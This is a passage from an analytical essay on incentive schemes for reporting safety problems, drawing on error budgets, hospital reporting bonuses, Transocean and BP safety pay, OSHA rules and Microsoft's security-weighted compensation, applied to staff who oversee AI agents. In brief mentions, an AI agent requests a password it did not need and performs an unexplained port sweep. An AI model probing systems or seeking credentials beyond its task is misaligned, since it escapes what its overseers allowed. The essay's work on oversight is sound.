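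None of this decides whether a product team must stop releasing new features when its service keeps failing. Google uses an error budget for that. The team agrees in advance how reliable the service should be, and whatever falls short of perfection is its budget. For a service that receives N requests and has a target success rate of s, the budget is

N × (1 − s)

A service with a million requests in four weeks and a target of 99.9% has a budget of 1,000 failures. Under the workbook's example policy, a team that has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks halts all releases, except urgent repairs and security fixes, until the service meets its target again. A single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget requires a postmortem and at least one highest-priority repair. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation or what the policy requires.

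The budget gives developers their own reason to be cautious, because a careless release uses up the allowance of failures that they need for later releases. The people who maintain the service also no longer have to win an argument to delay a launch, because both sides agreed on the limit when no particular launch was at stake.

### When the on-call engineer lets it run

An error budget suits services that fail often and in small ways, but not a test in which even one escape from a sandbox may be unacceptable. It also counts only failures that somebody has defined beforehand. An agent's unexplained request for a password would use up none of the budget, because the server rejected it, as it should. For such anomalies, a company still depends on the engineer who receives the page.

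An on-call engineer may receive too many pages. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* warns that people who are paged often start to skim or ignore pages, and may miss a real one. It recommends at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift, because handling one properly, including the review, takes about six hours. Yet team leaders at Toyota's Kentucky plant apparently cope with hundreds or thousands of calls a day between them. Each leader has only a few workers, stands close by and can usually clear a call within a minute. If a company adds monitors for its AI agents without adding people to answer the alerts, those alerts will become more likely to be skimmed or ignored.

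Raising the threshold for an alarm is easier than fixing its cause, and it isn't always a bad choice. The engineers who ran Bigtable, Google's database system, once had so many alerts that they had no time to fix the causes. They temporarily relaxed the service's target and switched off the email warnings, then used the time they gained to make the repairs. A team that wanted only to keep releasing software could relax its target in the same way and skip the repairs. Google's book allows teams to loosen a target to release faster, so the error budget restrains them only if someone outside the team has to approve the change.

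Other on-call engineers have time to investigate but don't know enough about the system. The book describes an alert that arrives for the fourth time in a week, after the first three had a harmless outside cause. A tired engineer is tempted to assume the fourth does too. OpenAI's responders may have reasoned similarly about the port sweep of 27 June 2026. Written instructions help with faults that have happened before, but when a model behaves in a new way, the engineer needs to reach someone who understands it. She also needs permission to pause the run while she waits for an answer, because otherwise she has to justify the pause before she understands the behaviour.

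Google's workbook describes the company's own methods, and it gives more examples than comparisons with teams that work differently. It does show how reviews can fail, through a deliberately bad postmortem that lists four owners for the document and hardly any for the repairs. Each of the four might have assumed that another would follow up. The workbook recommends a single owner, with as many collaborators as necessary, because repairs without a clear owner are less likely to get done. A team can name an owner for every repair without naming anyone in its account of the mistake.

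## Paying for reports and paying for a clean record

The Google engineer who quickly reversed his bad release received two bonuses, but his colleagues awarded them after they knew what he had done. An organisation that promises money in advance has to choose something to count. Some American hospitals have paid trainee doctors to file safety reports. Oil and construction companies have more often used a clean-record bonus, which employees earn only if they record few or no incidents, so reporting one can cost them money.

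### Two reports a year at Duke

Hospital staff report only a small share of the events that harm patients, and doctors report less than other clinicians. Trainee doctors are a good group to encourage to report, because their reports tend to concern more serious events than those of nurses or pharmacists. Trainees at Duke University Hospital filed 74 of its 16,498 safety reports in the year before it began paying them to report.

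*Improving Resident and Fellow Engagement in Patient Safety* (Turner, Bae and colleagues, 2018) describes a scheme in which medical trainees received a payment if those in their training programme averaged two safety reports each over the year. The payment was about $200, according to *Financial incentive boosts patient safety reporting by medical trainees* in Becker's Hospital Review. In the first year, trainees filed 1,288 reports, 7% of the hospital's total, and 57% of trainees earned the payment. They filed 1,234 reports in the second year and 1,350 in the third.

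A seventeenfold rise is too large to put down to chance, but Duke had changed more than the pay, so nobody can tell how many of the extra reports were due to the $200. Volpe, Mrozowski and Green (2018), in *Should Trainees Get Paid to Submit Patient Safety Reports?*, note that the hospital also introduced a new online reporting system and an educational programme. Rumack, in *Incentives Can Drive Change in Residents' Patient Care*, supports the scheme and adds that Duke compared training programmes on scorecards and forwarded reports to leaders who could act on them. She thinks it unreasonable to expect incentives to work alone.

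Because the target was an average, trainees who filed nothing could be paid if their colleagues filed enough. This gave them a reason to wait for someone else to report, as in the volunteer's dilemma, but it also gave their colleagues a reason to remind them. Across the hospital, trainees averaged only about 1.4 reports each in the first year, so many programmes must have fallen short. The target also limited padding, because programmes earned nothing for exceeding it.

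Oregon Health & Science University offered trainees a retirement benefit worth 1.5% of their salary, along with an educational campaign, to increase reporting of adverse events. *A novel approach to increase residents' involvement in reporting adverse events* (Scott, Weimer and English, 2011) found that reports rose 5.6-fold. *Financial Incentives and Education May Increase Adverse Outcomes Reporting Among Residents*, in Becker's ASC Review, puts the number of trainees at 680 and adds that their reporting of near misses rose from 6% to 27%. Near misses give useful warning, but they are also the easiest events to find for someone who needs another report.

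Hospitals have increased reporting without paying for it. *Adverse event reporting* (Tevis, Schmocker and Wetterneck, 2020) describes a 230% rise in trainees' reports after a hospital gave them a safety orientation and simplified the reporting system. Education alone did less at the hospital in *Patient safety event reporting expectation* (2013), where most trainees still reported nothing, probably because trainees received no formal feedback on their reports. Reports grew by a larger factor under the paid schemes, but Duke started with so few that almost any effort would have multiplied them.

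Paying people can also get them to report things that embarrass them. *Show me the money, I'll show you my complications* (Cook-Richardson, Addo and Kim, 2022) studied a hospital that paid surgeons to report complications in their own operations, and found that reporting rose. In aviation, waiving a penalty has a similar effect. A hospital that can't protect surgeons from lawsuits or gossip can use payment to offset some of the discomfort of reporting.

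### Whether the reports were any use

These figures measure how many reports staff filed, not how many problems were fixed. Volpe and colleagues put the cost of Duke's scheme at $197,000 a year, or roughly $150 for each trainee report. They argue that this is worthwhile only if the reports improve care, and that the money might be better spent on telling trainees what happened to their reports.

More reports can make a system worse at finding the serious ones. *Implementation of a novel TRIZ-based model* describes a health centre that taught its staff to recognise adverse events. They then reported more, but many of the extra reports were nonessential and added to the burden on the reporting system. The centre responded with lessons of 10 to 15 minutes on what to report in each kind of work. If training alone can have this effect, paying for each report could easily make the problem worse.

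Duke's totals stayed high for three years, but the scheme was running throughout, so they can't show whether trainees would have kept reporting once the money stopped. Designs have changed elsewhere. In 2023–24, University of Colorado trainees at Denver Health, one of the university's teaching hospitals, earned money partly by reaching a set number of reports as a group and partly by individually attending at least two meetings about specific reports (Anstett and LaFond, 2024, *CU GME Quality & Safety Programs 2023-2024 Annual Report*). For 2026–27, the University of Colorado School of Medicine's *GME Quality and Safety Incentive Program* pays most trainees up to $1,000 for training modules and for taking part in reviews of safety events, but nothing for the number of reports.

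Paying trainees to attend reviews makes it harder to earn money with a trivial report, and it includes them in the meetings where people decide what to fix. Attendance is easy to count, but a trainee can sit through three reviews without contributing to any of them. The school also aimed for 85% of trainees to receive more than $500 in 2024–25. A bonus that nearly everyone expects starts to look like salary, so it may do little to encourage a doctor who is unsure whether to report an incident.

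There is little sign that Colorado's trainees filed reports in bulk. According to the University of Colorado School of Medicine's *Quality & Safety* page, they filed 936 between July and December 2025, and more than 830 different trainees filed at least one. If a few people had been chasing money, the number of reports per person would have been much higher.

### The refinery and the rig

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people. The refinery's workers earned bonuses for low rates of injury and illness, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). In 2007 an independent panel found that workers had feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions. That fear alone could have kept them quiet, so the case does not prove that the bonuses discouraged reporting. But the rates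 that determined the bonuses could stay low while the danger grew, because problems such as corroded pipes and faulty alarms injure nobody until they cause an accident.

Transocean's bonuses for 2010 show the same weakness. The company owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico that April and killed 11 people. It still told shareholders that 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, asked it to justify this claim, and Transocean (2011) explained its method in reply.

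Safety determined a quarter of each senior executive's target bonus, and Transocean calculated that quarter from two measures with equal weight:

- The injury rate was the number of deaths, illnesses and injuries needing more than minor first aid, per 200,000 hours worked. One death counted the same as one cut that needed stitches. The target was 0.73 and the result 0.74, which earned 95.2% of the target payment.
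- The severity rate gave each incident a score for the harm it could have done, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death. Managers where the incident happened chose the score, and the company reviewed it. The target was 38.0 and the result 35.4, which earned 134.8%.

The average was 115%, so the formula produced more than the full safety bonus in the year of the disaster. The board's pay committee then set the injury-rate half to zero because of the deaths, as the chief executive had recommended. That left a safety payment of 67.4% of its target.

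The executives' total bonus was 44.8% of target, because they earned nothing on the measures for cash flow and new rigs. Safety contributed 16.85 points of that (a quarter of 67.4), or about 38% of the payout. Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011) gives the chief executive's bonus as $374,062, so about $140,000 of it was for safety. Dittrick's *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* reports that, after press coverage of the bonuses, the executives said they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the families of the dead.

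There is no evidence here that anyone hid an injury. Even with honest records, the formula would have obscured the disaster, because it averaged one rig's catastrophe with a year of ordinary work on more than a hundred others. The committee had the discretion to correct such a result and had done so before. It paid no bonus for safety in 2008 and cancelled the executives' entire bonus in 2009, both times after workers died. Its milder decision in 2010 is hard to defend by the same reasoning.

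### How common the bonuses are and what they do

GAO surveyed American manufacturers in 2010 and estimated that 22% rewarded workers for low rates of reported injury, while 14% rewarded behaviour such as reporting near misses or suggesting improvements. Among manufacturers with at least 250 workers, 45% rewarded low rates. Customers may be encouraging rewards for low rates. Of the contract manufacturers whose customers asked for their injury rates before signing, 38% had such rewards, compared with 13% of those whose customers did not ask. A manufacturer whose customers ask could lose a contract by recording injuries honestly, even if it pays no bonuses.

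There is little evidence that rewards for low injury rates suppress reports. GAO found six studies of safety incentives, and only two of them examined reporting. Neither found an effect, but both relied on workers' impressions of how much people reported, and only one covered rewards for low injury rates. Researchers usually could not see workers' medical records, so they could not identify workers who were injured but did not report it.

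In studies that count injuries, a lower rate may mean that fewer people were hurt or that fewer reported it, since the workers have a financial reason to report less. Hinze (2002) found fewer injuries where construction companies rewarded safe behaviour and no effect where they rewarded low injury rates. Gangwar and Goodrum (2005) found lower injury rates on construction projects with incentives, but the improvement was short-lived.

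The experts GAO interviewed held firmer views than the research findings. Several thought that workers would hide injuries when the injury was minor and the reward large, and that a team reward would make this more tempting. If a whole crew loses its bonus when one member reports a sprained wrist, the others have a reason to talk him out of reporting it. Duke's team target used the same peer pressure to encourage reporting.

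A low count can also mean that few incidents happened. In *Needlestick reduction with pay-for-performance program*, trainees at a hospital earned $400 for each safety target they met, and needlestick injuries fell from an average of 18 a quarter to 12. Doctors have a strong reason to report a prick from a used needle, whatever happens to the bonus, because they may need urgent treatment against infection, whereas an engineer who sees an AI agent do something odd has no such reason to report it.

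### The regulator's three positions

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, uses employers' injury records to decide where to send its inspectors. Bonuses for a clean record could therefore mislead OSHA as well as the employer. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, David Michaels, who ran the agency under President Obama, said that OSHA strongly disapproved of prizes for not reporting injuries and of bonuses for managers who drive down injury rates. In June 2011 the agency banned such schemes at the model workplaces it exempts from routine inspection. One of its regional offices estimated that almost 20% of its model workplaces were breaking the new rule.

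OSHA preferred small rewards for taking part in safety activities. Its suggestions, listed in Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012), included T-shirts for safety committee members and a party when everyone finished training.

In May 2016 OSHA went further, issuing a rule that barred all employers from punishing workers who report injuries. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs* (2018), OSHA's explanation of the rule treated incentive schemes as generally suspect because they might tempt workers not to report or to pressure one another. Eight industry groups sued, but a federal judge in Texas refused to block the rule. Safety+Health's *Dec. 1 enforcement deadline for recordkeeping anti-retaliation provisions remains on track* reports that OSHA kept to its plan to enforce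 it from December 2016.

In an October 2018 memorandum, under the Trump administration, OSHA changed its position and said incentive schemes could be "an important tool to promote workplace safety and health" (quoted in Littler's *About Face OSHA Clarifies Safety Incentive Programs*). Employers could reward low injury rates as well as near-miss reports. OSHA Law Blog's *OSHA Clarifies Agency's Position on Drug Testing and Safety Incentive Policies* (2018) explains that they would break the rule only if they withheld a reward to penalise someone for reporting. The memorandum itself, Stille's *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs* (2018), advises employers that give bonuses for low injury rates to counteract any deterrent to reporting, for example by also rewarding people who identify hazards or by checking how willing staff are to report.

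The rule's text stayed the same while its interpretation changed with the government, so neither interpretation is much evidence of what the bonuses do. The 2018 advice says, however, that a bonus for a low rate may need something to balance it.

### Why a bonus changes work that it doesn't mention

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard explanation of these failures in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Suppose an engineer divides her effort between shipping features, t₁, which her manager can measure, and looking into anomalies, t₂, which he can't. The company pays her a₁ for each unit of effort on features and a₂ for each unit on anomalies. Her effort has a personal cost C that depends only on the total. She chooses t₁ and t₂ to make this as large as possible:

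a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

Another hour of work tires the employee equally whether she spends it on features or anomalies, so she spends it on whichever pays more. She will do both only if the pay rates for features (a₁) and anomalies (a₂) are equal. But the manager can't measure her work on anomalies, so he can't pay for it, and a₂ is zero. Any bonus for features then draws all her effort away from anomalies. If the company needs both, it may do best to pay no bonus at all. Holmström and Milgrom assumed that people on a fixed salary still do some work willingly, and without a bonus she has no reason to object to spending part of it on anomalies.

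The conclusion is weaker if work on one task also advances the other, as when an investigation uncovers a bug that was delaying a feature. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested putting the measurable tasks in one job and the unmeasurable ones in another. A company that wants to keep its launch bonuses could then assign anomaly investigations to staff who don't receive those bonuses.

Clean-record bonuses create a further problem because the employees who earn the bonus also write the record. Suppose a team loses 1,000 of its bonus for each anomaly it records. The company hopes the team will respond by repairing the causes. If a repair takes extra work that the team would want 600 to do, and prevents one anomaly in the following quarter, it saves the team 1,000 and looks worthwhile. But the team can save the same 1,000 with no extra work by leaving the anomaly out of the record.

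The company might reverse the scheme and pay 200 for each report. A team that files one report for each of its 20 anomalies then earns 4,000 a quarter. If it splits each anomaly into five reports, one for each log file or affected server, it earns 20,000, and somebody has to read 100 reports to learn about 20 anomalies. The team also has even less reason to make repairs, because an anomaly that recurs brings in at least 200 every quarter.

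| Scheme | What the team does | Effect on its pay | Entries the company sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 1,000 for each recorded anomaly | Records all 20 | −20,000 | 20 |
| Lose 1,000 for each recorded anomaly | Records none | 0 | 0 |
| Earn 200 for each report | Writes one report per anomaly | +4,000 | 20 |
| Earn 200 for each report | Splits each anomaly into five | +20,000 | 100 |

Staff can game both kinds of payment, but paying for reports is safer than paying for a clean record, as long as the company has enough people to read the reports. Staff who are paid for reports may file duplicates, which a reviewer can merge, whereas nobody can investigate an anomaly that went unrecorded to keep the record clean.

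### When payment weakens a person's own reasons

The team in this example cares only about money. Real employees usually have other reasons to report, and a bonus that crowds those out could be counterproductive even if nobody cheats.

Psychologists usually test whether rewards reduce interest in a task by giving subjects an enjoyable puzzle, which some solve for a reward and others for nothing. The experimenter then leaves the room and secretly times how long each subject keeps working on it. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (1999), by Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan, combined 128 such experiments. Subjects who had expected a reward for completing the task later spent less of their free time on it, by about a third of a standard deviation. Unexpected rewards had no such effect, and praise tended to increase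 interest.

Judy Cameron and David Pierce had reached a milder conclusion from 96 experiments in *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation* (1994). They found no general harm from rewards, only a small negative effect when people expected a tangible reward simply for doing the task. Their 2001 review with Katherine Banko found that rewards could increase people's interest in dull tasks, and few people enjoy filling in incident forms. Neither side's experiments fit reporting very well, since engineers report anomalies out of concern or duty rather than enjoyment.

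*Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, found that a small payment reduced charity collections more than a larger one did. Pairs of Israeli high-school pupils collected donations door to door. Those who only heard a talk about the importance of the cause collected about 239 shekels on average. Pairs who were also promised 1% of what they collected, paid from the researchers' own funds, averaged about 154 shekels, and those promised 10% averaged 219.

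In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which began fining parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents in those centres roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fine ended. Parents may have stopped feeling guilty once they could pay for the extra time. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that parents had not known how staff might react to lateness, and learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. If a company announces a small deduction for an unreported anomaly, its staff could likewise conclude that they face nothing worse for staying silent.

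Duke's results don't contradict this, because its trainees had written only 74 reports in a year, which left little unpaid reporting for the money to crowd out. At an AI company where worried engineers already report oddities, a token payment could crowd out more. The day-care result also suggests caution about starting a payment as an experiment, because unpaid reporting might not recover after the payment ends.

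### The hospital units with more errors

Managers who pay for more reports, or for fewer, assume that they know whether a high count is good or bad. Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), a study of errors in giving drugs in eight hospital units, showed how misleading that assumption could be. Trained investigators counted the errors over six months, using patients' charts and what staff told them. Edmondson also surveyed the nurses about their managers and teams, and she expected the best-led units to have the fewest errors.

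Nurses in units with high error counts gave their managers better ratings for coaching and setting direction, and thought more highly of their team's performance. The highest count was about ten times the lowest. An observer who knew neither the counts nor the survey results then spent time in the units. He found that nurses talked openly about mistakes in the units with high counts and were afraid of being blamed in the units with low counts.

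Edmondson concluded that the well-led units were probably more willing to reveal mistakes, rather than making more of them. She later called this psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can take risks such as admitting an error or asking a naive question. The study covered only eight units and had no way to count undetected errors, so it can't show how much of the difference came from willingness to report. But GAO found four other studies that related an employer's general safety culture to reporting, and in three of them staff reported more where the culture was good.

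The number of recorded events is the number that happened multiplied by the share that staff report. Suppose one team has 10 anomalies and reports 90% of them, while another has 20 and reports 20%. The records would contain nine events for the first team and four for the second. A clean-record bonus would reward the second team, which has twice as many problems and conceals most of them. A payment for each report would favour the first team, but it would pay the same amount to a team that had 45 anomalies and reported 20% of them.

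### Paying for something harder to fake

One remedy is to base payment on what results from a report. *Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents* (Vijayan and Limon, 2022) describes a children's hospital in California that tied its financial incentive to the solutions trainees proposed for problems they had reported. The hospital also taught trainees about reporting and told them what happened to each report. Monthly reports rose from at most two to an average of 10.4. As at Duke, nobody can separate the effect of the money from the effects of the other changes, but trainees could not have earned it just by repeating the same complaint.

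Suppose the 20 anomalies in the example come from eight underlying causes, and the company pays 500 for each cause that a reviewer outside the team confirms. The team earns 4,000, the same as an honest team earned at 200 a report, and gains nothing by splitting anomalies into more reports. But staff can't know in advance which reports will qualify. An engineer who thinks an odd log entry has a one in twenty chance of mattering expects only 25 for reporting it, which may not be worth her effort. Yet a company most needs to hear about anomalies while they are still unexplained. It should therefore thank people for every report made in good faith, tell them what became of it, and pay only for confirmed causes.

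A company can also audit for anomalies that staff saw but did not record. Starting in 2010, OSHA inspectors checked about 350 workplaces for unrecorded injuries by comparing injury logs with medical records and interviewing workers. They were supposed to consider whether a bonus had discouraged reporting, but the agency didn't tell them how, and its offices applied the instruction inconsistently. A gentler approach is to look for groups that never report anything. Colorado's medical school aimed to cut the number of training programmes without any reports by 10% at each hospital.

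Audits work much better when the company pays no bonus for a clean record. Suppose auditors check a random tenth of the logs and fine the team for each unrecorded anomaly they find. If leaving out an anomaly saves the team 1,000, the fine must exceed 10,000 to deter it. Without the clean-record bonus, the team saves only the time it takes to write the report, worth perhaps 50, so a fine of just over 500 is enough to deter it. Even then, the company should fine people only for anomalies they noticed and concealed. If it also punishes them for those they missed, they have a reason to keep fewer logs.

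AI companies have an advantage over the researchers who could not see medical records, because an agent's logs exist even if nobody reports what is in them. A company can also plant harmless anomalies and count how many of them staff report. If staff report 12 of 20 planted anomalies, their reporting rate is about 60%, so 30 reports of real anomalies suggest that about 50 occurred. Managers can then tell whether a team files many reports because it has more anomalies or because it reports a larger share of them, which they could not do from counts like Edmondson's alone. Planted anomalies may well be easier to recognise than real ones, in which case this method overestimates the reporting rate and underestimates the number of real anomalies.

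Rewarding a whole team for repairs uses peer pressure better than a crew bonus for having no injuries, because colleagues gain from hearing about a fault early. The repairs have to be ones the team can make. Rumack describes how trainees at the University of California, San Francisco, became frustrated with hospital-wide targets that their own specialty could not affect, and became more engaged when each programme had its own goals.

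Before the company pays for a repair, someone outside the team has to confirm that it worked by checking the logs or trying to reproduce the fault. If the company relies on the team's own reports to judge whether the anomaly has come back, the team can earn the payment by not reporting it, just as it could with a bonus for a clean record.

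## Security in pay and performance reviews: Microsoft and other technology companies

A payment for each report or repair is usually small compared with salary, promotion and the annual bonus. In 2024 Microsoft made security count towards all three, after Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials.

The hackers had stolen a signing key, a secret code Microsoft's servers use to certify that a user has logged in, and used it to forge certificates. Global Relay's *CSRB says Microsoft security culture ‘inadequate’ after US government systems breached* dates the intrusion to May and June 2023. The hackers entered email accounts at 22 organisations (TechTarget, 2024) and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone (CIO Dive). The State Department noticed the unusual access to its mailboxes and told Microsoft, which had not detected it. The key dated from 2016. Microsoft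 had stopped replacing such keys by hand after an outage in 2021, and it had no automatic alert for keys that were too old.

In April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and outside experts set up to study major cyberattacks, published its findings on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange hack. *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024) quotes the Board as calling the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". The Board blamed a series of avoidable errors and a corporate culture that gave security investment a low priority.

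Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, in November 2023. Two months later it disclosed that Russian state hackers had broken into its executives' email, and it afterwards found that they had also accessed some of its source code (GeekWire, 2024). The breach came too soon after the launch to count against the programme. In May 2024 Satya Nadella, the chief executive, made security the company's top priority, and the changes to reviews and pay followed.

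### A priority for every employee

On 5 August 2024 Kathleen Hogan, Microsoft's chief people officer, told all staff that security would become a "core priority" in their performance reviews. Personnel Today's *Microsoft links security to employee performance reviews* reports that neglecting security could affect promotions, merit-based pay rises and bonuses. If security conflicted with another goal, staff were to put "security above all else". Verdict's *Microsoft links security accountability to employee promotion according to internal memo* reports that Hogan did not want staff to treat the priority as a "check-the-box compliance exercise".

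The instruction about conflicts may matter more than the threat to pay. A product manager who wants to delay a launch over a strange log entry can cite the instruction to his superiors, which makes the delay less risky for him. But the instruction helps only once somebody has recognised a conflict, and a manager in a hurry can decide that the log entry is harmless and see no reason to delay.

When everyone is responsible for security, it can also happen that no one is responsible for a particular anomaly. Suppose all six employees who saw the AI agent request a password had security as a core priority. At their next reviews, one could point to a training course, another to a batch of software updates and a third to a safer login system. Managers can use an annual review to reward work they can see, but it is a poor way to find out that somebody ignored a warning. All six could earn good marks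 even if none of them had reported the request, because their managers would not know that they had seen it.

The formula for the volunteer's dilemma shows roughly how little such a review might add. With six observers and a reporting cost of 0.1, the chance that nobody reports is 6.3%. Suppose credit is worth 0.05 to whoever reports, but the manager has only a one in five chance of hearing of the report and remembering it months later. The expected credit is then 0.01, and the chance that nobody reports falls only to 5.6%. If the credit were certain, it would fall to 2.7%. Writing down each report when it arrives could therefore achieve more than promising a larger reward.

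In addition to the general duty, Microsoft appointed deputy security chiefs for its engineering divisions, which gave some problems a named owner. An AI company could do the same within teams. Each person's goals would list the kinds of anomaly they must resolve, and everyone would still have a duty to pass on the rest.

### How much of the chief executive's pay depends on security

Senior executives have a security goal with a published weight. Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), a document for shareholders to read before they vote, covers the year to 30 June 2025. Nadella's target pay for that year was $60 million:

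| Part of target pay | Value at target | What determines the payout |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | Fixed |
| Bonus: revenue and operating income (70%) | $5.25 million | Formula |
| Bonus: security (10%) | $0.75 million | Board's judgment |
| Bonus: product, customers and stakeholders (10%) | $0.75 million | Board's judgment |
| Bonus: culture (10%) | $0.75 million | Board's judgment |
| Stock award | $50 million | Revenue growth, adjusted for shareholder returns |

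For the other senior executives, the three judged categories made up half of the bonus instead of 30%. If the three also counted equally for them, security was worth about 17% of the bonus. Microsoft merged two older categories, one for products and strategy and one for customers, to make room for security, so its weight came from other judged categories rather than from the financial goals.

The board can score each judged category from zero to 200%. For security, it could consider how executives found and reduced risks, how quickly the company responded to them, whether customers trusted the company and whether staff had a "security mindset". The board gave Nadella 140% for security, the lowest of his three scores. Its reasons included the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on the initiative, progress in areas such as protecting login systems, a new security programme for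 European governments, and help for more than 700 rural hospitals in the United States.

Most of these are things Microsoft did, and few show that its systems became harder to break into. Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) already included the figure of 34,000 engineers, early in the fiscal year. A board that judges executives by activity can find something to praise in almost any year. But the scheme doesn't pay executives for a low number of recorded breaches, so they gain less from hiding one than they would if it did. It also counts the discovery of risks in their favour, which gives them a reason to welcome bad news.

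Although security had a weight of only 10%, the board could use it to make a meaningful difference to Nadella's cash bonus, because the strength of an incentive also depends on how easily each score moves. The published results imply that revenue and operating income counted equally, and that each extra billion dollars of operating income above the target added about $165,000 to the bonus. Scoring 140% for security instead of 100% added $300,000, as much as another $1.8 billion of operating income would have.

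The stock award was much larger, with a target value of $50 million. Of that, 35%, or $17.5 million, depended on growth in revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. Security was not among the award's measures. Nadella could earn at most $1.5 million for his security work, and he would have lost $1.05 million if the board had scored it at zero. An executive who had to choose between making Azure safer and making it grow faster would earn more by choosing growth.

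The stock award gives executives some reason to care about security, because a serious breach could drive customers away and reduce the award's value. But large customers can't change cloud supplier quickly, and the damage may come years after the decision that caused it. Microsoft's executives also owned a great deal of its stock before 2023, and this did not prevent the culture that the Board criticised.

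The company can reclaim pay after misconduct or a correction to its accounts. Its summary of that policy does not mention security failures. The scheme also does not create the kind of personal liability that senior British bankers face.

### Three years of payouts

Security affected Nadella's pay before it had a formal weight in determining it. His bonus for the year to June 2024 was $5.2 million after he asked the board to reduce it to reflect his accountability for cybersecurity, according to GeekWire's *Satya Nadella’s pay tops $96M as Microsoft stock soars* (2025). His total pay that year was still $79.1 million, because most of it was stock.

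In 2025 the bonus rose to $9.56 million, or 127.4% of its target, and about 11% of it came from the security score. Total pay reached $96.4 million.

*Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) puts Satya Nadella's total pay for 2026 at $90.6 million and reports that weaker Xbox revenue reduced his cash bonus. But Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*, which relays figures from the Seattle Times, gives a cash bonus of $10.3 million, higher than the year before, and stock awards of $77.5 million, several million less than in 2025. The fall in his total pay therefore came from stock. Weaker Xbox revenue more likely reduced the stock awards than the bonus, because in 2025 Xbox revenue was one of the measures for the stock award and was not a separate measure for the bonus. Neither account gives his security score. If the weight and target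 stayed the same, security could have contributed anything from nothing to $1.5 million.

The most serious later failure made public began in July 2025, a week after the 2025 pay year ended. Hackers broke into hundreds of organisations that ran their own copies of SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft had issued a fix on 8 July, but it was incomplete and attackers found a way around it. Microsoft linked some of the attackers to the Chinese government. The attacks therefore belong to the 2026 assessment, and the 140% score for 2025 did not have to take account of them. Annual pay often has this problem, because a breach may come many years after the decisions that left the weakness in place.

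Microsoft's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) claims "significant progress" on the initiative and adds that the work is never done. The progress may well be real, since moving thousands of engineers to security tasks should fix many faults regardless of pay. But it is hard to attribute the progress to the bonuses. The initiative began eight months before the first year in which security had a weight in executives' bonuses, and Microsoft changed its staffing, training, management and reviews at nearly the same time, under pressure from Congress and its largest customer. No group of employees kept the old reviews, so there is no comparison group.

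The SharePoint attacks do not show that the incentives failed either, because they exploited one product and nobody knows how many other attacks the initiative prevented. Microsoft could provide better evidence by publishing how many security problems its own staff raised before and after August 2024, how long each took to fix, and how many were first found by outsiders. The weights show what the board was willing to pay for, but there is so far almost no evidence of how the incentives affected security.

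### Facebook's bonus without weights

Facebook had tried a looser version five years earlier. In February 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told employees that their bonuses would depend partly on progress on the major social problems facing the internet and the company. Facebook then faced criticism over false news, election interference and its handling of personal data. It added this goal to others, such as building new products and supporting the businesses that used its services, and gave none of them a fixed weight.

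If a company leaves out the weights, nobody can calculate that a goal is worth only 10% and ignore it, and managers can respond to a crisis they did not foresee when they wrote the goals. But employees can't tell whether a bad year for social problems would reduce their pay if revenue was good. They would learn this only from what the company paid, and if it paid a few generous bonuses after scandals, they would conclude that the goal didn't matter much.

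The bonus also depended on a single rating for the whole company, which applied to tens of thousands of people. An engineer who spent a month tracing a network of fake accounts might improve that rating very slightly, and everyone else would share the benefit. But if the work delayed the project her manager had assigned, she alone would get a lower individual rating. This is close to the volunteer's dilemma, except that no single person's effort is enough. Leaders can use a company-wide goal to communicate their priorities, but it gives each employee very little financial reason to act on them.

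### Rewards for using AI

Technology companies have more recently begun to reward employees for using AI, which can work against caution. In 2026 Meta, Facebook's parent company, bases employees' reviews and rewards partly on the results they achieve with AI. Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, announced in 2025 that it would consider employees' use of AI when assessing them, but later dropped the measure.

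AI use is easier to fake than results. An employee can question a chatbot all day without producing anything, just as a team paid per report can split one anomaly into five. Meta's emphasis on results avoids that problem but creates another for safety. An engineer credited for what her AI agents produce loses some of that credit whenever she pauses them. If she reports that an agent asked for a password it didn't need, she may also worry about seeming unable to manage her agents. This is a prediction, since nobody has published a measurement of how such rewards affect the reporting of anomalies, but it follows from the same multitask model that explains why launch bonuses draw effort away from investigations.

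A small weight for safety may not correct it. Take an engineer with a target bonus of $20,000, of which 10% depends on safety, 70% on shipping and 20% on other things. As at Microsoft, she can score up to 200% for safety. She notices an anomaly that would take a week to investigate:

- The investigation would raise her safety score from 100% to 150%. At a weight of 10%, this adds 5 percentage points to her bonus, or $1,000.
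- The delay would lower her shipping score from 100% to 85%. At a weight of 70%, this costs her 10.5 points, or $2,100.

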